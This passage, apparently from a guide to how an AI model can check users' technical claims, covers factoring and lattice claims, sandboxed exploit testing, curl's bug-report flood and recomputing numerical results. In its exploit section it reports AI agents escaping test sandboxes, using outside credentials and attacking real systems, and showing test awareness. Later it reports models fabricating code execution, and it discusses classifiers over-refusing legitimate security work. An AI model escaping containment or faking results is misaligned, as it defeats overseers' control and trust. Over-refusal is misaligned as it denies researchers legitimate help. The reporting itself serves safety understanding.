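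Schnorr's 1991 idea was to find relations using a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. A lattice point close to a certain target gives a u close to vN, and a small difference between u and vN is more likely to have only small factors. Finding very close points is manageable in low dimensions but takes an enormous amount of computation in high ones, so the claim depends on how many dimensions the method needs. The version of 3 March needed only 48 dimensions for a 400-bit number, according to the notes in *SchnorrGate*, a program that the lattice specialist Léo Ducas wrote to test it.

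The program lets anyone choose the size of the number and run the method. Ducas found that the method failed even on 40-bit numbers, which trial division factors in a fraction of a second, and that it would need a lattice of much higher dimension than Schnorr claimed. Independent tests are valuable because a failure like this could come from the tester's code instead of the method. David Wong recorded on his blog that a commentator named Sweis had suggested a test that needed no one's code, in which Schnorr would post the factors of an 862-bit challenge number that nobody had factored.

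In December 2022, Yan, Tan and colleagues revived Schnorr's method in *Factoring integers with sublinear resources on a superconducting quantum processor*, using a quantum computer to improve the search for close lattice points. The method needs one qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, for each dimension of the lattice. For a 2,048-bit key they took this to be 2 × 2,048 / log₂ 2,048, or about 372 qubits. Earlier estimates for breaking such a key ran to millions of qubits, and machines with several hundred already existed.

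As evidence, Yan and colleagues factored numbers of 11, 26 and 48 bits with 3, 5 and 10 qubits. The largest was 261,980,999,226,229. Trial division finds its smaller factor, 15,538,213, after trying fewer than eight million odd divisors. Fermat's method needs only about 13,500 steps because the two factors are fairly close together, and it factors the 11-bit number, 1,961, on its first try. For each number, the quantum chip produced only one of the relations, and an ordinary computer calculated the rest. They also acknowledged that any quantum speedup was unclear, because nobody knows how well the quantum step converges.

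Their experiment could show that the chip did its part of the work, but not that the method would scale. It still impressed careful readers such as Schneier (2023), who admitted in *Breaking RSA with a Quantum Computer* that most of the paper was over his head but saw "no obvious barriers" to scaling the method up about 50 times.

Khattar and Yosri (2023), in *A comment on "Factoring integers with sublinear resources"*, tested the method's scaling without a large quantum computer. They replaced the quantum step with an exhaustive search of all 2^m neighbouring lattice points, where m is the dimension of the lattice. This search was likely to optimize better than any real quantum machine, so if the method still failed, better hardware would not fix it.

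A run needs slightly more than 2m² relations, going by the formula that Khattar and Yosri took from Yan and colleagues. Comparing that number with the relations found shows how close each run came. The table uses the best exhaustive-search run at each size up to 100 bits:

| Size of N | Lattice dimension m | 2m² | Relations found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 11 | 242 | 247 | Factored |
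| 48 bits | 12 | 288 | 291 | Factored |
| 63 bits | 15 | 450 | 452 | Factored |
| 70 bits | 23 | 1,058 | 1,064 | Factored |
| 80 bits | 26 | 1,352 | 1,295 | Failed |
| 90 bits | 30 | 1,800 | 446 | Failed |
| 100 bits | 28 | 1,568 | 33 | Failed |

The 80-bit run failed with about 96% of the relations it needed. Khattar and Yosri tested only one number at each size and do not say when they stopped the failed runs, so a longer run might have succeeded. In parts of the text they even give 80 bits as the largest success, although in the abstract and results they give 70. The runs at 90 and 100 bits are much stronger evidence of failure, because they found only about 25% and 2% of the relations they needed. At 120 and 128 bits the program found no relations, but at those sizes Khattar and Yosri could run only the smaller of the two lattice sizes they had been using.

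The successes also serve as positive controls. Code that factors 40-, 48-, 63- and 70-bit numbers is probably a fair implementation of the method, so it is hard to blame the later failures on a bug. The successes also show how a claimant could be sincerely mistaken. Someone who stopped at 70 bits would have seen the exhaustive search succeed every time, and would have found no sign of a problem in the 48-bit experiment.

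The method already failed at 63 bits when the quantum step was simulated instead of replaced, but that failure would have been easier to dismiss as a fault of the simulation or its settings. Khattar and Yosri replaced the disputed quantum step with a perfect one, which showed that the problem was in the classical part. An assistant can do the same when a claim depends on hardware it doesn't have, or on a step the user promises to improve later, provided it can do that step by brute force on small instances.

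### Claims that no small run can settle

Sometimes an attack can be run only on the smallest version of a system. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview, on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The attack reduced the estimated work for HAWK-256 from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. Anyone with enough computing power can check that result by using the published code to generate fresh HAWK-256 keys and attack them. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimates fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ basic operations for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. Both attacks still require far too much computation to run. Recovering a HAWK-256 key confirms that the attack works, but the figures for the larger versions depend on the analysis behind them.

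Some quantum algorithms can't yet be run at even the smallest useful size. Peter Shor's 1994 factoring algorithm would break RSA on a large enough quantum computer, but Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported that 15 was the largest number a quantum computer had factored "without cheating". The case for the algorithm rests on a mathematical proof and estimates of the hardware it will need, since its small runs alone would make it look useless. Cloudflare warns against waiting until quantum computers beat ordinary ones at factoring, because even conservative estimates put that less than three years before they break real keys.

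An ordinary computer can simulate only small quantum computers. Storing the state of 30 qubits takes about 17 gigabytes, and each additional qubit doubles that. An assistant can use such a simulation to check a quantum algorithm for errors, but the lattice problems that fit in it are so small that ordinary methods solve them immediately.

Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for certain cases of learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret from many equations that are each slightly wrong. Much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers depends on versions of this problem. Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, wrote that the result would be an extremely big deal if correct, but would not quite break the main lattice-based systems.

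Chen's algorithm had no program to run. Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, advised being suspicious of such an algorithm's claimed speed until someone could code and test it. The algorithm failed because of an error in Step 9, not because of its speed. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found the error by reading the argument, eight days after the date on the paper. The step required a quantum state to repeat with a certain period, but it did not. Chen confirmed the error, said he did not know how to fix it and withdrew the main claim.

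*A Note on Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Shmueli, 2024) reported an error in Chen's paper two days before Wu and Vidick's discovery, but Shmueli withdrew the note on 19 April. An assistant that reports a mistake in a long proof may also be wrong, so it should name the exact step and, where possible, test that step separately. Running the whole algorithm on small lattices was never a realistic way to find Chen's error. But the error also showed up as a mismatch in the number of vectors in a quantum state, so someone who already suspected Step 9 might have caught it by counting the vectors in a tiny example.

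Anthropic's lattice results of 30 November 2026 raise a different difficulty, because the main algorithm is slower than existing attacks at every size that matters today. An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm for some structured lattice problems, which are related to those behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards meant to resist quantum computers. The algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, so it eventually grows more slowly than any exponential but faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

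If a user claims only that a method is eventually faster, losing on small instances does not refute the claim. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 16 the old attack needs 2⁸ steps and the new one 2⁶⁴. At n = 256 they need 2¹²⁸ and 2⁵¹². The new attack is still slower at n = 2,048 but faster at n = 4,096, where it takes 2¹⁷²⁸ steps against 2²⁰⁴⁸. Timing both on small instances would suggest that the new attack is hopeless, and no computer could reach the sizes at which it is faster.

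The Cryptography Incident Review Group saw Anthropic's results in advance and assessed them on the day they came out. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes the group as a panel of 21 independent cryptographers. The group called the scale of the attack "galactic". According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), it found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported 2¹⁰⁰⁰ as a number of qubits, which is a very different quantity.

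The attack's advantage appears only as n, the size of each structured block in the lattice, grows. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n fixed at 256 and gain security by using more blocks, so moving to a stronger version of either standard does not bring the attack closer to the sizes where it has an advantage. Anthropic said in a statement quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) that it had tried and failed to extend the method into a threat to widely used systems. It still lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and the review group expects others to improve the attack soon.

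According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, pointed out that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target do not exist. But Anthropic published the main claims in the language of the proof assistant Lean, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, so a computer could verify the argument without running the attack.

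A user who brings a similar claim will rarely have a formal proof or 21 cryptographers. The assistant can still run any classical parts of the method, simulate individual quantum steps on a few qubits and evaluate the formula for resource use at the key sizes in use. An error in any of these could invalidate the claim. Even if they are all correct, the claimed advantage at very large sizes still depends on the proof.

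## Safety limits when the claim is an exploit

Some users claim to have found a flaw in software that other people rely on, and they bring an exploit, which is a program or file that takes advantage of the flaw. Testing an exploit could hurt people, unlike factoring a 60-bit number that the assistant has just generated. A user might say that a specially made image causes a popular image library to write outside its own memory. Such a flaw can sometimes let an attacker take over any program that opens the image.

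The assistant can test the claim by opening the image with the library in a sandbox, but this carries three risks. The user's code could damage the machine or escape the sandbox. The test could reach someone else's system. And if the claim is true, the assistant will have helped confirm a working attack.

### Containing the code

The user may not know what the code does, especially if a chatbot wrote it. The code might delete files or fill the disk by mistake, and a malicious user's code might search for passwords. The assistant can catch only some of this by reading the code first, so it should run the code only where little harm is possible.

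The sandbox should be disposable, so that nothing the code changes survives the run. It should have no network connection, which stops the code from sending data out or attacking other machines. It should hold no passwords, access keys or private files, so that code that gets past the other limits has none to steal. Caps on processor time, memory, disk space and running time contain programs that never stop. If the assistant needs the network to install the library, it can do that first and move to a sandbox without a connection before adding the user's file. It should treat whatever the code prints as data, since the text could contain instructions aimed at the assistant.

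Many sandboxes are containers, which share the core of the host machine's operating system, so an exploit for a flaw in that core could affect the host. A virtual machine is safer for testing such an exploit because it runs its own operating system. If the user claims to have found a way out of the kind of sandbox the assistant is using, the assistant should not test the claim there, because a successful test would be a real escape.

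Isolation can also fail when specialists set it up. TechSpot reported that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed in 2026 that earlier Claude models had taken unauthorized actions against real systems during cybersecurity tests with unusually permissive conditions. Anthropic paused its external cyber evaluations and added containment and monitoring before restarting them. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and exploited Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) states that the company's new security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was not involved.

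In these incidents the AI agent crossed the boundary, so an assistant has to monitor its own behaviour as well as the user's code. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Most of the scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. Compared with earlier Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often produced text expressing suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

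If a test can't run because the library won't install or a file is missing, the assistant should report that and not look for a way around the sandbox's limits. OpenAI advises its security customers to keep such work away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and to test the sandbox's boundaries regularly. Whoever runs the sandbox should do that boundary testing, not an assistant checking a user's claim.

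### Keeping the test away from other people's systems

The assistant should test the exploit against a target it sets up itself. For the image library, it should install the exact version the user named. For a web server flaw, it should run a private server, and for a flaw in a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain), it should use a private copy of the blockchain. The user's script may contain the address of a real system, which is another reason to cut the network connection.

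A private target also makes it easy to run controls. As a positive control, the assistant can install an old version of the library with a published flaw and check that the harness detects the flaw. As a negative control, it can check that an ordinary image opens without error. The assistant should also confirm that the user's demonstration calls the real library. If the demonstration contains its own copy of the supposedly faulty function, a crash is not evidence of a flaw in the real library.

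OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates how much the target matters. In its example, a user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw in web software. The default GPT-5.5 refuses and offers defensive help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. For a user with approved access, GPT-5.5 builds a vulnerable server and an exploit to run against it, but declines to try the exploit on a live address. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for specialised authorized work, will do that. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show how it intends the models to behave, not how reliably they do so.

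Some claims concern a system the assistant cannot copy, such as a company's website or a bank's internal system, so testing them requires the owner's permission. Companies with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, usually publish a list of the systems and methods it covers, and the assistant can check the proposed test against that list. If the owner has not given permission, the assistant should not try the attack, but it can help the user report what they have already observed to the owner.

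### When the attack works

Confirming that a single exploit works gives a user little, since they could run it themselves, but picking out the two that work from 50 AI-written exploits helps them much more. Repairing a failed exploit helps an attacker even more. If an image meant to exploit a library does not affect it, the assistant can correct mistakes in its own set-up, such as using the wrong version, and report the failure if the image still has no effect, but altering the image until it works would be exploit development.

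The assistant should also stop at the least dangerous result that answers the question. A memory-checking tool can show that the library wrote to memory it shouldn't have, which is enough to confirm the user's claim. Showing that an attacker could use the error to take control of the machine would add danger, and the maintainers can usually fix the flaw without that demonstration.

The possible harm also depends on what attackers already have. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. An AI system that helped an attacker find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have given that attacker a serious advantage. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same help would provide no advantage today. Published flaws can still be dangerous, because attackers can build exploits from public reports and patches. For this reason, Anthropic blocks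 Fable from generating such exploits automatically.

If the attack works on software that people are using, the assistant should stop testing and help the user with coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately, gives them time to prepare a fix (many researchers allow 90 days), and then publishes the details. The assistant can check whether the flaw is already known and whether the newest version still has it, then look for the project's security contact. If nobody answers, the user can contact a coordinating body such as the CERT Coordination Center in the United States.

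The report to the maintainers should include the version and settings, the smallest input that triggers the problem, what happened, and what the assistant did not test. The user should reproduce the result before sending the report, or at least understand it well enough to answer questions. After GPT-5.6-Cyber found two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, OpenAI's researchers similarly validated the findings before reporting them privately to Google, which issued a fix.

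### False reports and the curl project

The strongest practical argument for testing comes from the people who receive reports of security flaws. curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, is in billions of devices. In 2019 the project began paying for such reports. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, wrote on his blog in January 2026 that the bounty had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. But the share of correct reports had fallen from over 15% to below 5% in 2025, as more people reported flaws that a chatbot had made up.

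Stenberg had estimated in July 2025 that each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour. One report in 20 was correct, so the team spent at least 30 person-hours for every real vulnerability. curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

A test before submission could have prevented much of this. Suppose that five of every 100 reports are correct, and that a sandbox test rejects nine in ten of the incorrect ones and none of the correct ones. The maintainers would then receive 14 or 15 reports, about a third of them correct. AI tools had already helped curl. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of problems he had found with them, which led to about 50 fixes, mostly for ordinary bugs.

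By April 2026 Stenberg was receiving far fewer reports of invented flaws, but a flood of competent reports, many of them good, took hours a day to handle. Reproducible demonstrations don't reduce that load, because somebody still has to fix the flaws they reveal. A proposed patch would help the maintainers more than a longer description.

A demonstration also can't establish whether a bug is a vulnerability. In May 2026 Stenberg described a scan of curl in which Claude Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged another to be an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives, including behaviour that curl's documentation already described. An assistant can avoid such mistakes by reading the documentation as well as running the code, and by reporting "the library writes outside its memory on this input" instead of "critical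 vulnerability confirmed".

### What the developers allow

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits finding or exploiting flaws in a system without its owner's authorization. It exempts security work on systems the user owns or operates, and work within the terms of an authorized bug bounty or a disclosure policy. Testing an image library on the user's own computer appears to be exempt.

Anthropic places tighter limits on Fable, its most capable model for general use. It screens requests with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous uses. Penetration testing, an authorized attempt to break into a system, is a normal part of security work, but a criminal could make the same request. So Anthropic blocks these requests on Fable until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the version released in September 2026 is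 allowed to look for flaws but not to develop exploits for them.

A block on Fable does not necessarily end the test. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the Claude apps by default pass a blocked request to an older Opus model and label the reply. The classifiers check everything the model reads, so an exploit in an attached file can trigger the switch even if the user's message is harmless. If two models ran different parts of a test, the assistant should mention that in its report.

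OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, focuses on how much practical help an answer gives. In the 2025 versions, a model should not provide detailed, actionable steps for illicit or harmful activities, though it may discuss the subject in general terms. Under the Model Spec, models acting on a user's behalf should also stay within the agreed scope and limit side effects.

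Both companies give vetted security workers more freedom. The table combines the tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, with those that OpenAI announced for its Daybreak programme in August:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First tier | Defense Access: malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Daybreak Blue: finding flaws, malware analysis, checking patches |
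| Tier for offensive work | Red Team Access: penetration testing, exploit development | Daybreak Red: advanced flaw research, exploit validation |
| Open to individuals | First tier only | Both tiers |
| Highest tier | Specialized Access: authorized tests of critical infrastructure | None beyond Red |

The main difference for a lone researcher is in the third row. Anthropic lets individuals get help checking a flaw, but only organizations can get help developing an exploit. OpenAI accepts individuals for both tiers after verifying their identity, and since September it has required them to use hardware security keys. Neither company lets approved users attack systems without authorization. OpenAI counts even ordinary security work as abuse if the user lacks permission or goes beyond it.

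Anthropic and OpenAI used to differ more on who should get access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was giving only about 40 organizations access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was trying to make its tools widely available to defenders.

Removing the filters around a model may change little if the model itself is trained to refuse. OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. These requests are far more dangerous than checking one image against one library, so Blue users may still be able to test a reported flaw.

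### The cost of refusing

Refusal is reasonable when the assistant cannot tell whether the user has permission, or when the only possible test is an attack on a live system. But much of the harm from refusing falls on honest researchers. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that it rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* collected similar complaints from developers who wanted to check their own code. Most of them could still get an answer from Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

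Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. On Fable 5, even research tests of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, fell into a category where Anthropic allowed many requests but blocked a large fraction. Anthropic has since loosened the limits. Fable 5.1 reduced interventions per session in Claude Code by about 60%, and Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 cut cybersecurity blocks by about another 60% in early testing. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported high refusal rates for defenders across the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

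Refusing every test would also leave maintainers worse off. A user who cannot get a claim checked may send it to them anyway, as happened to curl, or run the code on their own computer without a sandbox. A contained test usually seems better than a refusal when the user already has the file and anyone can install the library. The case for refusing is stronger when the user wants the assistant to sort through a large batch of exploits, improve one that failed, or attack a system it cannot copy.

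When the assistant refuses to test an exploit, it can often still check whether the function named in the claim exists, whether the project has already fixed the problem, and whether the documentation describes the behaviour. It can also help write a private report that clearly marks the exploit as untested. It should explain that it refused because of the kind of test involved and that it has not found out whether the flaw is real. Otherwise, a user who already believes they have made a major discovery may take "too dangerous to test" as confirmation.

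## Recomputing numerical results

Many technical claims are about a number, such as the yield of a reaction, the return on a trading rule or the value of a physical constant. The assistant can recalculate the number in the sandbox and check whether the result matches. This easily catches arithmetic errors, but it will miss a deeper mistake if the assistant copies that mistake along with the rest of the calculation.

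### Rebuilding the calculation

Suppose a user has simulated bacteria that multiply continuously at a rate of 100% an hour, and reports that after one hour there are 2.594 times as many as at the start. Rerunning the user's program will give the same result. But under continuous growth at that rate, the number of bacteria N obeys dN/dt = N, so it grows by a factor of e, about 2.718, in an hour. The program took ten six-minute steps and added 10% at each, which gives 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.594.

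The assistant should therefore write its own program from the stated definitions, ideally without seeing the user's answer, and read the user's code only if the results disagree. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, had AI agents redo the analyses in 48 social science papers from the data and a description of the methods. In early trials the agents could see the published results and often copied them. With the results hidden, the best agent got the sign right for 91% of its coefficients, while always guessing "positive" would have been right for 68%. Over 80% of its values fell within 1.96 standard errors of the published ones, a common margin for statistical noise. An assistant has normally already read the user's number, but it can pass only the definitions to a fresh instance of the model.

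A recomputed number may differ from the user's because the description left out a detail, even if the user's number is right. One of the papers didn't explain that the code 200 in its data stood for Democrats, and an agent that guessed 100 got different results. Kohler and colleagues attributed the largest share of the differences to gaps like this, although human reviewers confirmed only 33 of the 49 causes they checked. The assistant should ask the user about any choice the description leaves open before calling the number wrong.

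Many of the biggest mismatches came from differences in units. The reported figures were in dollars, for example, while the dataset was in cents. If two results differ by a factor of almost exactly 100, 1,000 or 57.3 (the number of degrees in a radian), the assistant should check the units first.

The assistant should also try limiting cases, where the answer is already known. A formula for the period of a pendulum of length L has to approach 2π√(L/g) as the swings get smaller, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The bacteria program passes the obvious test, because the population stays the same when the growth rate is zero. Failing a limiting case is strong evidence of a mistake, but a program can pass and still contain a large error.

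### Step size, precision and random seeds

The error in the bacteria program comes from its step size, and the assistant can detect it without knowing the right answer by increasing the number of steps. With 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps, the program gives 2.594, 2.653, 2.685 and 2.701. Each change is about half the one before, so the remaining changes should add up to roughly the last one, 0.016, which puts the final answer near 2.718. If the user's result keeps changing like this, the number they reported depends on their step size as well as their model.

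The assistant should double the number of steps each time, because comparing one step with the next can make a result look settled when it isn't. For example, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, and doubling the number of terms adds about 0.69. But each term after the millionth adds less than a millionth, so the total would seem settled if the assistant checked it one term at a time.

If the steps get small enough, rounding errors become a problem. Programs usually store about 16 significant digits, and subtracting two nearly equal numbers can lose most of them. For x = 10⁻⁸, the expression (1 − cos x)/x² should be very close to 0.5, but an ordinary program returns 0 because it rounds cos x to exactly 1. An assistant can catch this error by repeating the calculation with more digits and seeing whether the answer changes.

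Extra digits matter most when a user claims that something is exact. For example, a user might compute e^(π√163) and get a whole number. Ordinary 16-digit arithmetic can only represent multiples of 32 at that size, so any result would be whole. With 40 digits the value is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, which is extremely close to a whole number but not exactly whole.

Simulations that use random numbers need several runs with different seeds, the values that start the random number generator. For example, an estimate of π from 10,000 random points in a square has a standard error of about 0.016, so a result of 3.1416 is that accurate mostly by luck. Each additional reliable digit takes about 100 times as many points. A user may have tried many seeds and reported only the best result, so the assistant should choose its seeds beforehand and report the average and spread of its results.

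New seeds won't expose every problem. Physicists calculate the electron's magnetism as a series of ever smaller corrections. For part of one correction, a Japanese group, Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues, got 7.604 ± 0.140, while Volkov (2024), in *Calculation of the total 10-th order QED contribution*, got 6.857 ± 0.081 by a different route. The gap was about 4.5 times the combined uncertainty. In *Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment* (2024), the group split the calculation into 389 pieces and compared them with an earlier calculation by Volkov. No single piece clearly disagreed, but 98 pieces with a common structure tended to differ in the same direction. When the group recomputed those 98 with far more random samples, its total fell to 6.800 ± 0.128.

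That shift was almost six times the uncertainty the group originally gave. Aoyama and colleagues concluded that both programs were correct and that the old sampling had a hidden bias. Only a second calculation, built differently, revealed the problem. Rerunning the old calculation with new seeds but no more samples might well have repeated the bias.

### Choosing a tolerance

A recomputed number matches the user's figure if the difference between them is within a tolerance, which should be chosen to suit the claim. A user who quotes 2.594 implies an accuracy of about 0.0005, and the true value is far outside that range. With a tolerance of 5%, the same figure would pass, because it is only 4.6% too low. That tolerance is good enough for deciding how large a dish to use. But if the user says that the missing 4.6% reveals a new law of growth, a 5% tolerance makes the check useless, because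 it ignores the difference the claim is about.

The tolerance allowed when comparing results can change how reproducible a whole field appears. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Gay, Miske and colleagues (2026) repeated the original analyses on the original data for 143 papers and rated 53.6% of the papers precisely reproducible. The figure rose to 73.5% when they also accepted effects within 15% of the original effect or P values within 0.05 of the original P value.

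If the assistant can't match a complicated result, it may well have made the mistake itself. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents one number to reproduce from each of 100 machine learning papers, with the tolerance fixed in advance. The best agent reproduced the number for 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models, and no agent did so for more than 15% of those without code. Some of the published numbers may be wrong, but the agents also gave up early, using on average only 29% of their computing budget in failed attempts. Their most common error was to write out the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures.

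In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading agent set-ups on 93 tasks from 12 research areas, and the best fully reproduced only 13. For a long calculation, the assistant should ask the user for intermediate values, compare them one at a time with its own, and look for the cause of the discrepancy at the first value that differs.

### What running code does not fix

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably models do shorter calculations. Its test, AtmosCoder-Bench, has 436 problems from 13 textbooks on the atmosphere and air pollution. The model writes a Python function, the test harness runs it, and every requested quantity must be within 5% of the reference answer. The model gets up to five attempts to produce code that runs, but it can't retry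 after a wrong answer. If a textbook gave no answer, three models from different developers had to agree on one. An expert reworked the calculation for every problem.

Some models also answered in prose, doing the arithmetic themselves. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs. "Reasoning" means that the model worked through the problem at length before answering:

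| Model | Code, reasoning | Code, no reasoning | Prose, reasoning | Prose, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | – | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.8 | 90.1 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 93.3 | 82.6 | – | – |
| Qwen-3.5-397B | 93.2 | 90.5 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 91.1 | 81.7 | 90.2 | 83.1 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 88.5 | 79.4 | 85.5 | 80.3 |
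| Qwen-3.5-9B | 76.9 | 63.4 | – | – |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | – | 41.1 | – | – |
| ClimateGPT-70B | – | 3.1 | – | 4.1 |
| ClimateGPT-13B | – | 0.8 | – | 3.7 |

Running code made little difference to the capable models' accuracy, which ranged from 1.4 points lower than with prose to 3.0 points higher. Reasoning added 2.7 to 13.5 points, so working out the method seems to have mattered more than having a computer do the arithmetic. The ClimateGPT models, which their developers adapted for climate questions, often failed to write code that ran.

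Code helped when a model knew the method but didn't carry it through. In one problem, models had to calculate the flow of water vapour near a cloud droplet, which is negative because vapour moves from moist air to drier air. Several models wrote the law with its minus sign but then reported only the size of the flow. The final answer included the minus sign in 6 of 18 prose runs and 14 of 18 code runs.

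Running code doesn't correct a wrong method. In another problem, air flows at 3 metres per second into a cyclone 500 km in radius, through a layer 1 km deep, and the task is to calculate how fast the air rises. The answer is 0.012 metres per second, but most of the model set-ups returned 0.006 in at least one run. The wrong answer has the right units and behaves sensibly in limiting cases, but comparing inflow with outflow reveals the error. About 9.4 billion cubic metres of air flow in through the sides every second, and an updraft of 0.006 metres per second would carry away only half of that.

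Different models can make the same mistake. On a problem about the effect of the Earth's rotation on gravity, 27 of 48 runs gave exactly half the right answer. On one about water vapour, 21 of 48 dropped the same term and gave an answer 5.5% too low, which a check with a 10% tolerance would have accepted. So if an assistant asks several models to recompute a user's number, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two groups of physicists who used different methods.

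Models also tend to solve a familiar problem instead of the one they were given, which is a particular risk when a user's theory is unusual. Ran and colleagues altered 67 of the problems so that the standard method no longer worked. In one, they changed "east wind", which blows from the east, to "eastward wind", which blows towards it. In 8 of 27 runs, the model's answer still had the sign that fit the original wording. The weakest model failed 36% of the altered problems whose originals it could solve, and the strongest failed 3%. The figure for the strongest is probably too low, because a problem was included only if a leading model could solve it.

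Knowing the claimed answer may make an assistant's recomputation less reliable. On a separate set of 670 problems, models scored 12 to 27 points higher when they chose from four answers than when they had to compute one, after Ran and colleagues corrected for guessing and removed faulty problems. Some models calculated a wrong value and then picked the nearest option. An assistant that already has the user's number could similarly adjust its calculation until the result matches.

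The description of a calculation can differ from the calculation itself. One problem about the smell from a factory required a particular set of coefficients for the spread of the plume, and 21 prose answers named that set but used another. An assistant that says it followed the user's method should be able to point to the line of code that implements it.

Ran and colleagues also found ten cases of fabricated execution, in which a model claimed to have run code or computed a result when nothing was run. Eight came from the ClimateGPT models and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. In one, ClimateGPT-70B invented a session with a grading tool that did not exist and gave the result as 1,500,000. When the harness ran the model's actual program, it returned 0.000005, which was correct. The search found no cases from GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek-V4-flash. It didn't cover the other leading models and looked only for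 telltale wording in final answers, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

### Formulas that match a constant of nature

Some users bring a formula that gives a constant of physics to many digits. Often it is the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism and has an inverse of about 137.035999. The constant has no units, so its digits don't depend on human choices such as the length of a metre, and people have long hoped to find a simple formula for it. Collins and colleagues, who collected fringe papers on the subject, show an AI model's response affirming a "mathematically exact relationship" between the constant and the golden ratio.

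The mathematician Armand Wyler found a more respectable formula for the fine-structure constant, built from powers of whole numbers and π. According to Physics Today's *A mathematician's version of the fine-structure constant* (1971), it agreed with the measured value to within half a part per million. The report suggested that such a match was very unlikely to be luck.

Three months later the magazine printed a reply from the physicist Ralph Roskies in *A new pastime*. He had programmed a computer to try combinations of powers of 2, 3, 5 and π, and in under 30 seconds it found five more formulas that matched the measurement as well as Wyler's did. Another reader offered 4π³ + π² + π, which is 137.0363 and was also within the experimental error at the time.

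A rough count shows why matches are so easy to find. Suppose a search covers ten million expressions with values between 1 and 10,000, spread evenly in logarithm, so that as many fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21. Values within one part in a million of the target, above or below, take up 0.000002 of that range. The expected number of matches is

10,000,000 × 0.000002 / 9.21 ≈ 2.2.

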